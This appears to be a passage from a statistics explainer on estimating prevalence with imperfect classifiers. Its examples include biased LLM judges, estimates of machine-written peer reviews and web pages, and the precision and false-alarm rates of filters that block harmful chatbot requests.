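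*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several sources of such preferences. A model may favour the label that appears most often or last in the examples, or a word that was common in its original training text. The subject matter of the input and the number of tokens (word pieces) in a label's name can also make the model favour that label.

A preference that adds a constant to a label's log-odds has the same effect as a class prior. Suppose a model is given three "Yes" examples and one "No" and treats them as a sample of the cases to come. It would then add log 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of "Yes", so a case that should get a 50% probability of "Yes" would get 75%.

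One remedy, contextual calibration, gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A". Any preference for one label must then come from the prompt or the model. If the model answers "Yes" to this input with a probability of 80%, the user subtracts log 4 from the log-odds of "Yes" for every real case. This assumes that an empty input should give every label the same probability, so the result is at best a classifier with equal class priors. A user whose classes are not equally common still has to apply prior correction.

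*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) measured how the examples in a judge's prompt affect its judgments. One model answered questions about videos, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with the correct one and replied "Yes" or "No". The study kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. The table shows the results for one dataset, NExT-QA, where human graders accepted 56.5% of the answers.

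| "Yes" examples, out of four | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

Three "Yes" examples raised the acceptance rate by about 30 points, but three "No" examples did not lower it. The pattern was the same in the other dataset, where the rise was about 20 points. If the examples had simply set a prior, the "No" examples would have lowered the rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so "No" examples only offset this tendency.

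The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because only one set of examples had three "Yes" labels, and that set also had a different mix of question types. The results of a test with single examples were consistent with it, though, including for a set with the usual mix. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the much stronger models available now.

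The first three rows make the judge look more reliable than it was. With the first balanced set, it disagreed with people on 82 of the 200 answers, and its acceptance rate was close to theirs only because it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

Changing the prompt also invalidates an earlier calibration. With one "Yes" example in the prompt, the judge's sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 62%. With three, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell to 24%. A team that used the old error rates to correct the new acceptance rate of 86% would estimate an accuracy of 135%. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several sets of examples.

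### Machine-written peer reviews

Studies of machine-written text face the same problem on a larger scale, and one influential study avoided classifying individual texts at all. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences came from language models. They treated the sentences of all the reviews as a mixture

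(1 − α) P + α Q

where P is the distribution of human sentences, Q is the distribution of machine-written ones, and α is the share they wanted to know. The method assumes label shift.

For P, the study used reviews from the ICLR conference between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. For Q, it used reviews that a language model wrote following the conference's reviewing instructions. It recorded how often each adjective appears in human-written and model-written sentences, and chose the α that makes the adjectives in the new reviews most probable. EM maximises the same kind of likelihood, using a classifier's probabilities instead of P and Q.

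Much of the signal comes from a few words. "Meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence from the ICLR 2024 reviews as in one from earlier reviews. If language models wrote about a tenth of the 2024 sentences, as the full method estimates, they must have used the word more than 300 times as often as human reviewers did.

To validate the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human-written and machine-written reviews, with known machine-written shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR 2023 and within 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference whose reviews were not used to fit the model. The best of three methods that classify individual texts was off by up to 6.2 points on ICLR and 11.2 points on other conferences.

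| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2024 | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL 2023 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP 2023 | no data | 16.9% |

The true share in the first column should be close to zero, so those figures show the size of the method's error. The estimated share did not increase significantly in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Correcting grammar and spelling with ChatGPT hardly raised the estimate, but text that a model had expanded from a reviewer's notes counted as machine-written. The estimates therefore don't show that reviewers let a machine judge the papers.

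### More recent estimates

A later study of ICLR reviews, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), applied the method of Liang and colleagues to each review separately and counted those with an estimated machine-written share above 15%. In 2025, 26.7% of reviews passed this threshold, compared with 3.3% of papers. Counting reviews this way is a return to classify and count, on texts much shorter than the whole collection for which Liang and colleagues validated the method.

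*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely machine-written and that more than half had some machine involvement. Pangram, which sells the detector behind these figures, also tested it on reviews from 2022, and it labeled none of them as entirely machine-written. False alarms therefore probably explain very little of the 21%, unless human reviewers have started to write more like machines. But this test doesn't measure how many machine-written reviews the detector misses, so the true share may be higher.

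It is easier to establish that the share of AI-generated text is rising than to establish how large it is. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) used a classifier that flagged 19.2% of summaries of Japanese research grants for the 2026 financial year. A direct estimate gave a different level, but both methods showed a stable share until 2024, a rise in 2025 and a sharp rise in 2026. *MELD* (2026) reports that the flagged share of texts from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026. In some AI-related fields, the detector's scores levelled off or fell in 2026. This may be because newer language models write differently, in which case Q has changed and the detector misses more of their text.

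A detector's error rates can differ widely between a benchmark and real use. In the largest recent study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to August 2026. They set their main detector to flag 1% of human texts in its benchmarks. On pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false alarms clustered within websites, so the detector was probably reacting to page templates.

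The benchmark's false-alarm rate was 1%, and the detector's average sensitivity for fully machine-written English was 72.5%. Correcting the 28.5% with these rates would have given an estimate of 38% machine-written text at a time when the true share was near zero. Visokay and colleagues instead measured false alarms on the old web pages, separately by language, length, type of website and how well connected the site was. Their statistical model also carries the uncertainty in these rates into the final estimate.

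An estimated 24% of pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with an interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English.

The old pages provide no machine-written text, so the detector's sensitivity has to come from benchmarks. On text from models of about 2023, it was only 36% for languages other than English. If the detector catches 72% of today's machine-written pages in those languages, the true share of non-English pages that are machine-written could be roughly half the estimate. The narrow interval for the whole web therefore depends on sensitivity assumptions that nobody has checked on current pages.

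### Filters for rare harmful requests

Companies also run classifiers on chatbot requests to block those in which people seek help with something dangerous. Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, its precision is 99%. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so its precision is about 0.9%.

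Catching every harmful request would raise the precision only to 1.0%. The filter would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half of its flags to be correct. Even with low precision, blocking everything it flags is better than having no filter if letting a harmful request through is more than about 105 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Most people would accept that ratio for requests for help with a weapon, but a precision of 0.9% would be indefensible for suspending users' accounts.

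Specificity also depends on which harmless requests people send. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports some error rates for filters that Anthropic built to stop users from tricking its models into giving dangerous information. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, but 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a much harder benchmark. At a fixed level of protection, larger filters generally made fewer of these errors.

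Suppose a filter flags 26% of harmless advanced chemistry questions and 1% of other harmless requests. If advanced chemistry grows from 1% to 3% of harmless traffic, perhaps because a university term has begun, total flags rise by about 40%. A team that assumed label shift would wrongly report a large increase in harmful requests.

Even without such a change, the confusion-matrix formula is nearly useless for estimating how common harmful requests are. If the true specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%, the formula gives a harmful share of 0.12%, about twelve times the real figure. A company would have to label about four million harmless requests to reduce the standard error to half of the real share. Having people read a random sample of flagged requests would work much better. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about nine harmful ones. Multiplying the harmful fraction of the sample by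 the overall flag rate and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of the harmful share of all requests, with a standard error of about a third of its value.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure in use. When almost all requests are harmless, the share that the filter refuses nearly equals its false-alarm rate. In the example, the filter refuses 1.009% of requests and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's later filters, compares refusal rates on real traffic from the first week after each system went into use. As with the sepsis alerts, measuring sensitivity would also require people to check cases that the filter let through.
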